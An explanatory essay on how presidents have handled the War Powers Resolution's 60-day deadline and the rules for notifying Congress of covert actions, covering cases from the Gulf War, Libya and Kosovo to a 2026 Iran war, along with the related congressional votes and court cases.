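The build-up to the Gulf War shows how much discretion the wording leaves presidents. On 9 August 1990, a week after Iraq invaded Kuwait, President George H.W. Bush reported that he had sent forces to the region and did not believe hostilities were imminent. He repeated this in November while sending enough troops for what he called an "adequate offensive military option". By the end of the year about 350,000 American troops were in the area, and the 60-day clock had not clearly started. Congress authorised the war on 12 January 1991, but by then the army was already in place and a United Nations deadline for Iraq to withdraw was three days away.

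Congress cannot count on a later report to settle the matter either, because the first scheduled update is due six months after the original report, about four months after a 60-day limit would have expired.

### The dispute over "hostilities"

The House committee behind the law chose the word "hostilities" because it was broader than "armed conflict". In its report, the committee said the word covered a confrontation in which nobody had yet fired but there was "a clear and present danger of armed conflict". It did not put that explanation into the statute. In June 1975 the senior lawyers of the State and Defense Departments sent Congress a narrower definition, in which hostilities meant that American units were "actively engaged in exchanges of fire with opposing units of hostile forces". Bridgeman and colleagues describe this as the first major blow to the law, two years after Congress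 passed it.

The executive can fairly argue that Congress left the word undefined and that somebody had to apply it. Just Security replies that the explanation given by the people who wrote the law should count for more than a later one from the branch that tried to block it with a veto. That is persuasive about what Congress meant, but in practice the president interprets the word first, and Congress needs a new law to correct that interpretation.

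The two definitions lead to different results when American forces help others fight. In 1981 the Reagan administration sent military advisers to El Salvador during its civil war and did not report them, arguing that they carried only sidearms and would not go on combat patrols. From 2015 American tankers refuelled Saudi aircraft that were bombing Yemen. Bridgeman and colleagues think this support almost certainly made the United States a party to the war under international law. But Americans were not exchanging fire with anyone, so the Obama administration filed no 48-hour report and the 60-day clock never started.

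Libya took the argument further, because there American forces were doing some of the bombing. They began air strikes on 19 March 2011 to protect civilians from Muammar Gaddafi's forces, and Obama reported the operation two days later. NATO took command on 4 April. On 20 May, the 60th day after the report, Obama wrote to congressional leaders that the United States now had a supporting role, which included drone strikes. In June the administration sent Congress a legal explanation. It argued that these were not the kind of hostilities the 60-day rule was meant to end, for four reasons taken together:

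- The mission was limited, and American forces were supporting NATO under a United Nations resolution.
- American forces faced little danger, partly because none were on the ground.
- The absence of ground troops also made escalation unlikely.
- The military means were limited, mainly to attacks on air defences and some strikes by Predator drones.

Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, told Congress that the administration was not challenging the law's constitutionality. The Office of Legal Counsel disagreed with his reading of "hostilities", and so did the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, which approved a text declaring that the drone strikes and the attacks on air defences were hostilities. The full Congress neither approved nor stopped the operation, which lasted until the autumn.

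In 2025 the Trump administration made a simpler version of the case. It had been bombing boats in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific that it accused of carrying drugs. When the campaign reached the 60-day mark in November, a senior official told the Washington Post that the law applied to "placing U.S. service-members in harm's way". Most of the strikes came from drones, launched from ships too far away for the boats' crews to hit. As Just Security reports it, the argument relied on neither an allied command nor a United Nations mandate. Just Security points out that the administration had filed a 48-hour report on the same kind of strike in September. Since no troops had entered a foreign country, the administration could only have filed that report because the strike counted as hostilities.

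Both arguments depend on low risk to Americans, and unmanned systems reduce that risk further. The executive's view has some support, because the statute concerns the "introduction" of American forces into hostilities and Congress passed it after a war in which tens of thousands of American troops had died. But the committee's definition covers a confrontation in which nobody has fired a shot, so it is hard to see why it should exclude a campaign in which only one side can fire. If the test is danger to the crew, bombing a building may start the 60-day clock if a pilot drops the bomb but not if a drone does. The Congressional Research Service concluded in its 2019 history that, under the Libya reasoning, a president could use drones against terrorists abroad without authorisation, and that Congress would probably have to amend the law to prevent this. A conflict fought that way could continue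 for years without reaching a deadline, however quickly its commanders chose targets.

### One conflict reported as many

During their war of 1980 to 1988, Iran and Iraq attacked shipping in the Persian Gulf. In 1987 the United States put Kuwaiti oil tankers under the American flag and escorted them, which led to clashes with Iran. President Reagan sent Congress six reports between September 1987 and July 1988. His administration maintained that isolated defensive reactions did not amount to hostilities under the law. It also argued that, even if they did, each clash had its own 60-day limit and ended long before reaching it.

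A navy that shoots back at an attacker and then stops has not obviously started a war, and Iran decided when many of these incidents happened. But in the *Oil Platforms* case, which Iran brought to the International Court of Justice over American attacks on its installations, American lawyers asked the court to judge the use of force in light of a "recurring pattern of attacks" and not only the latest one. As Just Security observes, the United States presented the clashes to Congress as separate incidents and to the court as a continuing threat.

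The Clinton administration used a related argument in Somalia. American troops had gone there in December 1992 to protect food deliveries, but on 5 June 1993 fighting broke out between Somali militias and the United Nations force that the Americans were supporting. Wendy Sherman, an assistant secretary of state, told two senior Republicans in July that the 60-day rule applied to sustained hostilities and that no administration had thought intermittent clashes required withdrawal. On 4 August, 60 days after the fighting began, Representative Benjamin Gilman suggested that people might remember it as the day the War Powers Resolution died. Congress later cut off funds for the operation beyond 31 March 1994, a withdrawal date Clinton had already announced.

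When Obama began bombing Islamic State in Iraq in August 2014, he sent Congress separate reports on operations at Mount Sinjar, the Mosul Dam, the town of Amirli and the Haditha Dam. Each operation had a distinct purpose, and the first three ended within days. The aircraft probably entered and left Iraqi airspace within hours. Just Security describes the early reports as a good-faith effort to keep Congress informed, but by September reports were arriving almost weekly and covered what had become a single campaign. Between October 2023 and January 2024, the Biden administration similarly sent repeated reports on strikes against Iran-backed militias in Iraq and Syria that had attacked American troops.

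The statute has no rule for deciding when two strikes belong to the same conflict. A shorter strike is easier to present as complete in itself, even if another follows within a week.

### Authority found in other laws

The 60-day limit does not apply if Congress has authorised the fighting, so presidents have also looked for authority in laws that do not mention the conflict or do not expressly approve it, most clearly in the case of Kosovo. On 24 March 1999 the United States and its NATO allies began bombing Yugoslavia to stop its repression of ethnic Albanians in Kosovo. On 28 April the House of Representatives rejected a declaration of war by 427 to 2 and an order to withdraw by 290 to 139, then tied 213 to 213 on a resolution supporting the air campaign. Three weeks later Congress passed an emergency funding law with billions of dollars for the operation. The 60th day after President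 Clinton's report to Congress was 25 May, and the bombing continued into June.

The Office of Legal Counsel's *Authorization for Continuing Hostilities in Kosovo* (2000) sets out advice the office gave in May 1999. The Supreme Court has long accepted that Congress can approve executive action by funding it. But Section 8 of the War Powers Resolution forbids inferring authority for hostilities from a spending law unless the law explicitly states that it grants that authority, and the 1999 spending law for Kosovo did not. The office reasoned that the Congress of 1973 could not limit how a later Congress authorised a war. It therefore treated Section 8 as only a background principle for interpreting later laws, and concluded that Congress had intended the bombing to continue.

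The first part of this reasoning is sound, since a legislature can generally depart from an earlier statute. The conclusion about intent is more doubtful. Congress had given explicit authority before, for Lebanon in 1983 and the Gulf War in 1991, and the House had just failed to pass even a resolution of support. A member could vote for the money because pilots were already in combat, without approving of the decision to send them. Section 8 was meant to prevent this kind of inference.

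Obama's change of position on Islamic State had larger consequences. On 23 September 2014, 46 days after his first report of air strikes, he told Congress that the campaign was covered by the 2001 authorisation, which permits force against those who carried out or aided the attacks of 11 September 2001. His officials argued that Islamic State had grown out of al-Qaeda in Iraq and was the "true inheritor" of Osama bin Laden's legacy. Critics thought this stretched the law too far, because the group had no part in those attacks and the law was now being used to support a long war against it. The 2001 authorisation has no expiry date, so if his officials were right, the 60-day limit does not apply to the campaign.

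### Why the courts did not decide

Members of Congress have sued over several of these conflicts, but judges have avoided ruling on whether a president had broken the 60-day limit. In the best-known case, *Campbell v. Clinton*, the Republican congressman Tom Campbell and 17 colleagues asked a federal court to declare that Clinton needed authorisation to continue bombing in Kosovo. They filed the case on 30 April 1999, two days after the House votes on the conflict. Judge Paul Friedman dismissed it on 8 June for lack of standing, meaning the members had not shown the kind of legal injury that entitles a person to sue. An appeals court agreed in February 2000, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case that October, so no court ruled on whether Clinton had broken the law.

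Judges in other cases gave different reasons for not intervening. In 1982 Judge Joyce Hens Green declined to decide whether American advisers in El Salvador faced hostilities and left the "subtleties of fact-finding" to Congress and the president. In 1987 a judge dismissed a suit by 111 members of Congress over the Persian Gulf, finding that their dispute was really with their fellow legislators. In December 1990 Judge Harold Greene rejected the administration's broadest claims of presidential war power but still refused to block the Gulf War, partly because a majority of Congress had not asked him to.

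The 60-day rule was supposed to work without a vote. In the El Salvador case, Judge Green herself said the deadline was meant to place the burden on the president to seek approval, so that silence from Congress would not justify a war. Judges can reasonably hesitate to help a minority that has lost a vote, but if a court will act only after a majority in Congress has objected, the president again benefits from Congress's silence.

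The courts were also too slow to affect a short war. Friedman ruled 39 days after Campbell sued, and Yugoslavia accepted NATO's terms two days later. The appeals court had agreed to hurry, but it did not rule until eight months after the fighting ended.

### Operations that ended before the report arrived

In Bridgeman's data, 17 of the 38 reports about hostilities described action that lasted only one or two days. The higher share given above comes from a later count limited to rescues and responses to threats.

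President Ford set the pattern with the Mayaguez rescue, which he reported on 15 May 1975, when American forces had already left the area. In an extreme example, President Clinton reported a June 1993 missile attack on Iraq's intelligence headquarters two days afterwards, saying that the action had been "completed upon the impact of the missiles". The 60-day limit has no effect in such a case because there are no troops to withdraw.

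Consultation was the only check that could have affected these decisions, but presidents usually gave Congress late notice instead. Ford's administration told congressional leaders about the Mayaguez operation before it began, but after he had made up his mind. The first President Bush gave them a few hours' warning of the invasion of Panama. President Carter consulted nobody in Congress before the failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran on 24 April 1980. His administration argued that the mission depended on complete surprise. The need for secrecy was real and the raid was quick, but the administration had had months to consult Congress, because the hostage crisis had begun the previous year. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee had also just written to ask for consultation. Shortly before the raid, Carter described a rescue plan to the Senate majority leader, Robert Byrd, but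 did not tell him that the operation had begun.

In June 2025 American aircraft bombed several Iranian nuclear sites. Less than a week later the Senate voted on a resolution that would have required President Trump to seek approval before taking further military action against Iran. Ruhl records that senators rejected it by 53 votes to 47, almost entirely along party lines. The resolution would have applied only to future attacks, the next of which came eight months later and began a much longer war.

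### Did the deadline change what presidents did?

Several presidents acted as if the 60-day limit mattered even while denying that it bound them. In 1983, both chambers voted to declare that the 60 days for Grenada had started on 25 October, the House by 403 to 23 and the Senate by 64 to 20, but they never agreed on a final law. On 17 November a White House spokesman said that Congress had no need to act because combat troops would be out within the 60 to 90 days, and they had left by 15 December. This is fairly good evidence that the deadline affected the withdrawal, or at least what the White House was willing to promise in public.

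President Reagan's first three reports on the Persian Gulf all fell within 60 days and only described the clashes. The last three came after that period, and each said that the administration regarded the incident as closed, or used similar words. There was little reason to add this unless somebody was thinking about the 60-day limit. Obama's letter on the 60th day of the Libya operation and his new legal argument on Islamic State suggest the same concern. The deadline changed what administrations wrote in each of these cases, but there is much less evidence that it changed the fighting.

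The biggest claim made for the law is that it has discouraged presidents from starting major wars alone. Up to the end of 2019, Congress had authorised every major American war since Vietnam at its outset. Bridgeman thinks the deadline may be one reason but warns that the reports cannot prove it. A president about to send hundreds of thousands of troops into battle has strong political reasons to share the responsibility with Congress. In January 1991 the first President Bush asked Congress for its "support", told reporters that he did not think he needed it, and signed the resolution authorising force without accepting that the law bound him. The pattern ended with the 2026 Iran war, which Congress did not authorise at its outset.

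Congress did little to deter presidents from ignoring the deadline. *War Powers* (2020), from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that the law requires no vote from legislators when a president sends forces into hostilities. That suits members who fear sharing the blame for a war that goes badly. Defense One's *Why the War Powers Resolution deadline doesn’t actually constrain presidents* (2026) concludes that the deadline had become a political symbol, with Kosovo and Libya as its main examples. That goes a little too far, given Grenada, but it fairly describes the conflicts that ran past 60 days.

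Political pressure from Congress sometimes restrained military action when the 60-day limit did not. Congress turned against the war in Yemen in 2018, after more than three years of fighting, and a condition it attached to a defence bill helped end American refuelling of Saudi aircraft. That December, Saudi Arabia pressed its Yemeni allies into talks that averted a battle for the port of Hodeida. Bridgeman and colleagues think the votes in Congress probably contributed, although President Trump later vetoed the resolution to withdraw. The 60-day limit played no part because no administration had ever acknowledged hostilities in Yemen.

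## What happened to the 60-day clock in the 2026 Iran war?

The 60-day deadline for the war on Iran fell on 1 May 2026. Congress had not authorised the war, and President Trump neither asked it to nor brought the forces home. He wrote to congressional leaders that hostilities had already ended with a ceasefire on 7 April. American forces bombed Iran again in May and much more heavily in July, and the war was still going on in late November. AI helped find and rank the targets at great speed, but the dispute over the war's legality went on for months.

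### Before the first strike

American forces spent about a month moving into position. Defending Rights & Dissent, a campaign group that opposed the war, complained that Trump had been "openly telegraphing" an attack for some time while Congress delayed. The voting record supports this. The Senate had rejected a resolution on Iran in June 2025, after the bombing of the nuclear sites. In the House, the Republican Thomas Massie and the Democrat Ro Khanna led a concurrent resolution that "sought to block the Iran war before it started", as Khanna put it in comments published by Demand Progress. The House did not vote on it until the war had begun. Legislators could have decided whether to permit an attack without knowing its date or targets.

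### The report of 2 March and the first votes

The war began on 28 February, and Trump sent his report to Congress on 2 March. The report described "precision strikes" and used the usual phrase "consistent with the War Powers Resolution". Trump first predicted that the war would last four to five weeks, according to CBS News, which would have ended it before the 60-day deadline.

In the first week of March, both chambers of Congress rejected resolutions to stop the war. According to ASA, a trade association that follows Congress, the House defeated the Massie resolution by 219 votes to 212, with two Republicans in favour and four Democrats against. If those four had voted with their party, it would have passed by one vote. The Senate rejected a joint resolution from Tim Kaine, a Virginia Democrat.

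The Council on Foreign Relations (2026) collected the reasons senators gave. Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, had voted in January to require authorisation for further military action in Venezuela. On Iran, he warned that the danger would "only grow" if Congress limited the president's options at that moment. Other legislators thought no authorisation was necessary because the United States was attacking only from the air. Neither argument was about a shortage of time to debate. Congress had not acted before the fighting started, and Young's argument suggests that a vote to restrain the president is harder to win afterwards, because it can then look like helping the enemy.

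### How a ceasefire became the end of hostilities

On 7 April Trump ordered a two-week ceasefire, which he later extended. On 13 April the US Navy began a blockade to stop Iran exporting oil. On 19 April an American destroyer fired on an Iranian ship, the Toushka, and disabled it. Marines then descended from helicopters and seized it.

As the deadline approached, Defence Secretary Hegseth suggested to a Senate committee that the 60-day clock could "pause or stop" during a ceasefire, according to Axios' *Trump declares hostilities with Iran "terminated"* (2026). Trump went further in his letter of 1 May, asserting that there had been no exchange of fire since 7 April and that the hostilities that began on 28 February "have terminated".

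Counting from the report of 2 March, the 60-day clock had run for 36 days when the ceasefire began. If the clock had only paused, Trump would have had 24 days left when fighting resumed, whereas if the hostilities had ended, any new fighting would start a fresh 60 days.

The letter did concede something that presidents usually avoid conceding, namely that American forces had been in hostilities since 28 February. That ruled out the argument that the clock had never started, and the remaining dispute was over whether it had stopped. Anderson (2026), in *Law and the Iran War, After the First 60 Days*, and Just Security both think it had not, for several reasons:

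- The statute requires the president to end "any use" of the forces covered by the report, and it applies when hostilities are imminent as well as when shots are being fired. Government lawyers have long taken "imminent" to mean a serious risk to American forces from hostile fire. The letter itself called the threat from Iran "significant".
- A blockade is an act of war. The Supreme Court treated one as conclusive evidence of a state of war in the *Prize Cases*, which arose from the American Civil War. The Kennedy administration called its naval operation around Cuba in 1962 a "quarantine" to avoid the word.
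- American forces had fired on the Toushka during the ceasefire.
- On the day he signed the letter, Trump told an audience in Florida, "We're in a war". He also indicated that he had been advised to say "military operation" to avoid legal problems.

Some facts supported the administration's position. The bombing had stopped for more than three weeks, and earlier presidents had also treated a lull as the end of a conflict. The claim about the Toushka may be literally accurate, since an exchange of fire requires both sides to shoot. But Anderson points out that earlier administrations generally kept this argument for clashes they could plausibly present as separate, with no clear expectation of more fighting. Trump, by contrast, was threatening to resume the bombing at any moment.

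The administration's position was also hard to reconcile with the blockade and the seizure of the ship. Either these belonged to the war reported on 2 March, which therefore had not ended, or they were new and needed new reports. Congress had partly covered such cases in 2023 by requiring a report after any unauthorised incident in which American forces are involved in an attack or hostilities. Anderson found no public sign that the administration had filed one.

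Fighting the following week made the claim harder to defend. On 4 May the United States launched Project Freedom, an operation with about 15,000 service members to help merchant ships through the Strait of Hormuz. American forces shot down Iranian drones and cruise missiles and destroyed six speedboats. Hegseth called the operation "separate and distinct" from the earlier campaign, and General Caine described the clashes as "below the threshold of restarting major combat operations". Trump suspended the operation on 6 May at the request of foreign mediators. The next day American aircraft struck the port of Qeshm and the city of Bandar Abbas. An American official said these strikes did not restart the war either, according to Axios' *Trump upends Democrats' strategy on Iran war powers* (2026).

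### Majorities without the force of law

Opponents of the war in the House used concurrent resolutions, which probably do not bind the president. Those in the Senate mostly used joint resolutions, which can become law, but Trump could veto them. The table lists the main votes.

| Date in 2026 | Chamber | Type of resolution | For–against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early March | House | Concurrent | 212–219 |
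| Early March | Senate | Joint | Failed |
| 16 April | House | Concurrent | 213–214 |
| 30 April | Senate | Joint | 47–50 |
| May | House | Concurrent | 212–212, so it failed |
| 3 June | House | Concurrent | 215–208 |
| 23 June | Senate | The same concurrent resolution | 50–48 |
| 24 June | Senate | Joint | Failed |
| 23 July | House | A new concurrent resolution | 214–208 |
| 23 July | Senate | A similar measure, which the White House said would lack the force of law | 47–49 |
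| 24 September | Senate | The concurrent resolution the House passed in July | 49–50 |

The Jerusalem Post counted the May tie as the third House defeat of the year. Lawfare, a website on national security law, counted two before the June vote and appears to have left out the tie.

The deadline changed at least one vote. On 30 April Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, supported a joint resolution for the first time because, she said, continuing the war past 60 days without authorisation was unlawful. Two other Republicans tried to authorise the war with conditions. Senator Lisa Murkowski of Alaska wanted measures of success and criteria for ending it, and Representative Tom Barrett of Michigan proposed restricting ground troops and ending combat before August.

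Senate leaders refused to give Murkowski's proposal priority because the deadline for introducing a bill under the law's fast procedure had passed on 1 April. But Anderson notes that if the blockade was a new operation, as the administration's theory implied, the period for introducing a bill on it was arguably still open.

The resolution that the House and Senate passed in June was a concurrent resolution. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, cites the New York Times as reporting that no earlier concurrent resolution to end a conflict had passed both chambers since 1973. Congress had passed joint resolutions before, including one on Iran in 2020, which Trump vetoed. NIAC (2020), an Iranian American organisation, cited that resolution later that year as a direction to withdraw.

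The Senate majority of 23 June was also fragile. Four Republicans voted for the resolution and one Democrat against it, while two Republicans, Mitch McConnell and Dave McCormick, did not vote. ABC News reported that a White House official attributed the result to "Republican absences". Two more votes against would have produced a 50–50 tie, so the absences could have changed the result. The official also argued that there were "no hostilities from which to remove U.S. forces", since they had ended on 7 April. The administration had already used this argument to avoid the 60-day deadline. The resolution's sponsor, Representative Gregory Meeks, insisted that it was still binding.

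The next day the Senate rejected a joint resolution that could have become law. Trump had met Republican senators that day and complained angrily about the earlier vote. Two of the four Republicans switched, saying they wanted to leave room for negotiations with Iran after the two governments signed a memorandum of understanding on 17 June. Roll Call's *Trump informs Congress of renewed military action against Iran* (2026) gives both the president's anger and the negotiations as explanations. The two are compatible, and either way senators were more willing to register disapproval than to send the president a bill. Before the end of June American forces had bombed Iran again, and Khanna called the strikes a "blatant violation" of the earlier resolution (Common Dreams, 2026).

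### A second 60 days

American forces launched new strikes on 7 July after Iran attacked merchant ships in the Strait of Hormuz. Trump sent Congress a report dated 10 July, apparently after the 48-hour limit had passed. It called the strikes "defensive" and "limited". On the same day he declared on social media that the ceasefire was "OVER", and on 13 July he reimposed the blockade. The Straits Times' *Trump sends Congress formal notice that Iran conflict has resumed* (2026) described the report as opening a new 60-day window. Representative John Larson, a Connecticut Democrat, called the idea of a new conflict with its own deadline "legally baseless" and said he would sue (Office of Rep. John Larson, 2026).

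The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that American forces had been bombing Iran for 12 days in a row by the time the two chambers voted on 23 July. Four House Republicans joined the Democrats to pass the new resolution, but Collins was the only Republican to do so in the Senate vote. Newsday's *House again OKs resolution seeking to halt military action in Iran* (2026) reported that Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, read out the names of 18 American service members killed since February. Mast argued that ending the mission would belittle their sacrifice. The senior Democrat, Meeks, cited the same deaths as a reason to end what he called an illegal war.

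The second deadline fell on about 7 September, counting from the day the report was due, and Congress still had not authorised the war. An exchange of fire on 31 August had been the first for a month, and the American counter-blockade was still in place. The Senate took up the House's July resolution on 24 September and rejected it by one vote. Republicans Collins, Murkowski, Rand Paul and Thom Tillis supported it, according to CBS News' *Iran war powers measure falls short in Senate, despite new GOP support* (2026). If one opponent had voted for it instead, the result would have been another formal rebuke but probably not a binding order, because the resolution was concurrent.

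### The lawsuit and the November elections

On the day of the September vote, NIAC Action sued in a federal court in Washington on behalf of Iranian Americans. According to Hurowitz, the suit relies on the Constitution's clause giving Congress the power to declare war. No ruling had been reported by early December.

The plaintiffs must first establish standing. Anderson, writing before they sued, thought service members sent to the war would have the clearest claim to it, although they may fear that suing would hurt their careers. States might also have standing, since some, such as California and Virginia, may have to refund university tuition to students called up to serve. Iranian Americans will have to show that the war has harmed them in a similarly specific way.

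The law on whether courts should hear such cases has become somewhat more favourable to plaintiffs since the Kosovo litigation. In *Zivotofsky v. Clinton* (2012), the Supreme Court held that judges must decide whether a president has violated a statute, and whether the statute is constitutional, even in foreign affairs. This ruling helps a claim under the War Powers Resolution more clearly than one based only on the Constitution. The plaintiffs can also cite the June resolution as evidence that Congress opposes the war, although the administration can reply that the Senate refused to repeat it in September.

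In November the Democrats won control of both chambers of the Congress that meets in January 2027. They will still need Republican votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, a delaying tactic that generally takes 60 votes to end, and will be far short of the votes to override a veto. Anderson (2026), in *Congress's Options for Ending the Iran War*, therefore expects them to wait for legislation that Trump cannot easily veto.

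Military funding is the obvious way for Congress to limit the war, because the administration was asking for $1.5 trillion in defence spending and Congress could attach conditions to it. But government lawyers could treat a spending law as approval of the war, as they did for the bombing in Kosovo. Anderson advises Congress to state in any such bill that the money does not authorise the war. CBS News' *Democrats want to force Trump to end the Iran war* (2026) found that the party had no clear plan.

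### Is the law dead?

When the deadline passed in May, Defense One called it a "toothless milestone." The war continued past two deadlines and a resolution passed by both chambers, which strengthened that view. Tom Campbell, the former congressman who sued over Kosovo, told the Washington Examiner that future administrations "will be emboldened" if Congress does nothing (*The long unanswered question of the War Powers Act’s constitutionality*).

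Anderson accepts that the 60-day limit does not force a president to stop, but argues that it still makes a war harder to continue. In this view, presidents practise "conspicuous compliance", adopting generous readings of the law and adjusting their operations to fit. An open violation would invite lawsuits and weaken their position when they need money from Congress. The deadline also lets members of the president's own party oppose him for breaking a rule, without having to call the war a mistake.

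There is evidence that the deadline influenced both the administration and Congress. Michael Glennon, who helped draft the War Powers Resolution, predicted in The National (2026) that the administration would ignore it, since even discussing the law or asking for an extension might appear to concede its validity. Instead, Trump claimed to have met the deadline and filed a new report in July, although he had called the requirement to seek authorisation "totally unconstitutional". Senator Collins changed her vote because of the deadline, and a House majority followed five weeks later.

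It is much harder to show that these consequences affected the fighting. Anderson wrote in May that resuming large-scale combat would sharply increase the legal risk but that nothing would stop Trump from doing it, and Trump resumed it two months later. The war was also unpopular for reasons that had little to do with the law, including American deaths and the price of fuel, so the election result does not prove that voters punished Trump for missing a deadline. Anderson is probably right that the law influenced how the administration described the war and gave some Republicans a reason to oppose it, but the law failed to limit how long a president can fight without Congress's approval.

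### Strike counts and legal deadlines

The table uses US Central Command's counts to compare the pace of the bombing with the legal timetable. There is no official count for exactly 48 hours, so the first row uses the counts for 24 and 72 hours as lower and upper limits. The 1 April figure is an estimate that assumes a steady pace between the published counts for 13 and 38 days.

| Legal or political event | Days since the war began | Targets American forces had struck |
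|---|---|---|
| Trump's report reaches Congress, 2 March | 2 | Between about 1,000 and 1,700 |
| Last day to introduce an authorisation under the fast procedure, 1 April | 32 | Roughly 11,000 |
| Ceasefire, 7 April | 38 | More than 13,000 |
| 60-day deadline, 1 May | 62 | Still about 13,000 |
| First House majority against the war, 3 June | 95 | About 13,000, plus the strikes in May |

When the report reached Congress, American forces had struck roughly a tenth of the targets they would hit before the ceasefire. Congress voted within days. If the early resolutions had passed and Trump had obeyed them, they could have prevented thousands of strikes. The 60-day deadline, by contrast, came more than three weeks after the main bombing campaign had stopped.

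A faster campaign does more damage within a fixed legal period. If AI lets forces keep up the pace of the Iran bombing, a president could complete a major air campaign before day 60 and truthfully report that it was over. The first phase of the Iran war came close to this, but nobody has shown that AI caused the ceasefire or determined its timing.

The 60-day clock failed because Trump claimed that the war had ended while a blockade was still in force, and because Congress could not assemble a majority in time and never reached the two-thirds needed to override a veto. Trump had about a month before the attack to consult Congress, and Congress had two months before the first deadline to authorise the war or vote to end it. Trump could have sent the same letter on 1 May even if analysts had found every target in Iran by hand, so the case cannot show that AI caused the clock to fail.

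## Have the covert-action notification rules been kept?

Presidents have usually notified Congress of covert actions, often before the operation began. An action is covert when the US government tries to influence conditions abroad and intends to hide its own part, for example by arming a rebel group through a third country. The rules on these actions depend on notice rather than a vote, and a president can tell eight members of Congress about an operation in far less time than both chambers need to vote on a war. In the best-known exceptions, presidents had weeks or months to give notice but didn't, mostly because they feared leaks or objections.

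### Findings and "timely" notice

In September 1970 Salvador Allende, a Marxist, narrowly won the most votes in Chile's presidential election. President Nixon told the CIA that month to arrange a military coup before Allende could take office. *The Agency and the Hill*, the CIA's history of its relations with Congress, found no sign in the agency's records that anyone informed the legislators who oversaw it. No coup took place that year, but part of the story reached the press in 1974 and caused an uproar. A Senate investigation later counted more than 900 major covert projects between 1961 and 1975, and several thousand smaller ones. Three-quarters of them had received no review outside the CIA.

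Congress responded in December 1974 with the Hughes–Ryan Amendment, which required the president to approve each covert action personally by signing a "finding" that it was important to national security. After signing, a president could no longer plausibly deny knowing about the operation. The president also had to give "timely" notice to the appropriate committees, of which there were six at first and eight once each chamber had set up an intelligence committee.

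The Congressional Research Service (2006) points out that Congress did not define "timely". In early briefings, officials spoke only to a committee's chairman, its senior minority member and one or two staff, who could not repeat what they heard to anyone else. A former staff director of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee said of this arrangement, "We were 'established eunuchs'." The new intelligence committees wanted to hear of an operation while they could still influence it. Daniel Inouye, who chaired the Senate intelligence committee, asked for notice "before irrevocable actions are taken".

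The CIA complained that the president now had to sign a finding for every minor propaganda effort. In 1978 the committees agreed that a single general finding could authorise routine, low-risk activities for a broad purpose such as helping other governments fight terrorism. Riskier operations still needed a specific finding. A general finding delegates authority in advance, because one presidential decision can cover many later actions, however quickly they follow one another.

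### The Iran missions and the Gang of Eight

On 4 November 1979 Iranian militants seized the US embassy in Tehran. Six Americans escaped and hid with Canadian diplomats until 28 January 1980, when a CIA team disguised as a film crew took them out of the country. The CIA also helped prepare the failed April 1980 attempt to rescue the hostages. Its operatives had entered Iran several months earlier to scout the embassy and buy trucks.

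The agency's director, Stansfield Turner, told the intelligence committees about each mission only after it was over. Most members accepted this, since a leak could have killed the rescuers and the people they were trying to save. Birch Bayh, then chairman of the Senate committee, took the delay as a sign of distrust. He suggested telling a smaller group in future, "so at least somebody in the oversight mechanism" would know.

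The Intelligence Oversight Act of 1980 limited notice of covert actions to the two intelligence committees and generally required it before an operation began. In "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests", the president could instead tell only the Gang of Eight. These are the chairmen and senior minority members of the two intelligence committees, the Speaker and minority leader of the House, and the majority and minority leaders of the Senate.

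The act also allowed for cases in which the president told nobody beforehand, but it required the president to then inform the full committees "in a timely fashion" and explain the delay. The Senate passed the bill 89 to 1. William Proxmire, the lone opponent, complained that the wording "really ends any kind of effective reporting requirement" (Prados and Jimenez-Bacardi, 2019, *The Barr/Cheney/Bush Turning Point for CIA Notifications to the Senate*).

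### Ten months of silence about arms for Iran

In August 1985 President Reagan approved an Israeli request to sell American-made anti-tank missiles to Iran, hoping to free Americans held hostage in Lebanon. That November the CIA arranged an aircraft for a second shipment. The agency's deputy director, John McMahon, found out afterwards and insisted on a finding. Reagan signed one on 5 December that approved the shipment retroactively, and another on 17 January 1986 to cover future sales.

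Reagan directed the CIA not to tell the intelligence committees about either finding. According to the CIA's history, he feared that they would object and that a leak could stop the release of more hostages. Attorney General Edwin Meese later testified that he had expected Congress to be told once the hostages were free, although the January finding did not say so. On that understanding, the timing of the notice to Congress would have depended on when the kidnappers released the hostages.

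A Lebanese newspaper revealed the sales on 3 November 1986. Reagan briefed congressional leaders on 12 November, 299 days after the January finding and about a year after the CIA helped with the shipment. On 25 November Meese disclosed that White House staff had used profits from the sales to help the contras, Nicaraguan rebels to whom Congress had barred military aid.

The administration then needed a legal defence of the delay. The Justice Department's *The President's Compliance with the Timely Notification Requirement of Section 501(b)* (1986), which Charles Cooper of the Office of Legal Counsel signed on 17 December, built it in four steps:

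- The Constitution gives the president broad authority over foreign relations, and secret diplomacy and intelligence operations are at its centre.
- Lawyers should interpret an unclear statute so as to avoid a conflict with the Constitution, which here means leaving the president as much discretion as the words allow.
- Congress chose the vague phrase "in a timely fashion" for these cases, although another part of the same law required officials to keep the committees "fully and currently informed".
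- Permission to withhold notice beforehand would mean little if the president had to reveal an operation halfway through.

Cooper concluded that the president could wait until disclosure no longer threatened the operation's success, and had "virtually unfettered discretion" to judge when that was.

The last step is the most persuasive, because a rescue can take weeks to prepare and may be in danger until it ends. But this reading sets no deadline for telling Congress about a long operation, and it lets the person who wants the secrecy decide how long it lasts. Cooper also thought the president could count several related operations as one and wait until all of them were complete before telling Congress. Within a year, the same administration took the opposite position on the Persian Gulf and counted each clash separately.

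The opinion was a hurried defence of a decision already made. Cooper admitted in a footnote that "urgent time pressures" had prevented a full analysis of both sides. His summary of the facts described a diplomatic initiative with limited arms shipments and left out the money for the contras, which Meese had disclosed three weeks earlier.

### Forty-eight hours or "a few days"

Other officials would not defend Cooper's reading. Robert Gates, nominated in early 1987 to lead the CIA, told senators that Congress should get notice in advance, or within several days in an emergency. William Webster, who got the job instead, agreed. In August 1987 Reagan promised to notify Congress within 48 hours "in all but the most exceptional circumstances".

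Senator William Cohen, a Maine Republican, wanted to write the 48-hour limit into law. Cooper told a Senate hearing that the Constitution sometimes entitled a president to withhold the information. Cohen asked how senators could know a president was using that power properly if nobody told them. McMahon, who had discovered the missing finding in 1985, supported a limit with no exceptions. Former CIA directors Turner and William Colby opposed a similar House bill. The Senate passed Cohen's bill 79 to 19 in March 1988, but the House never passed its own.

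Opponents of a fixed limit had a reasonable worry, since it could have forced President Carter to reveal the film-crew mission while the six Americans were still in hiding. The Iran arms sales were a much weaker case for an exception. They went on for more than a year, which left ample time to tell eight people, and the likelihood that they would object was a reason to consult them.

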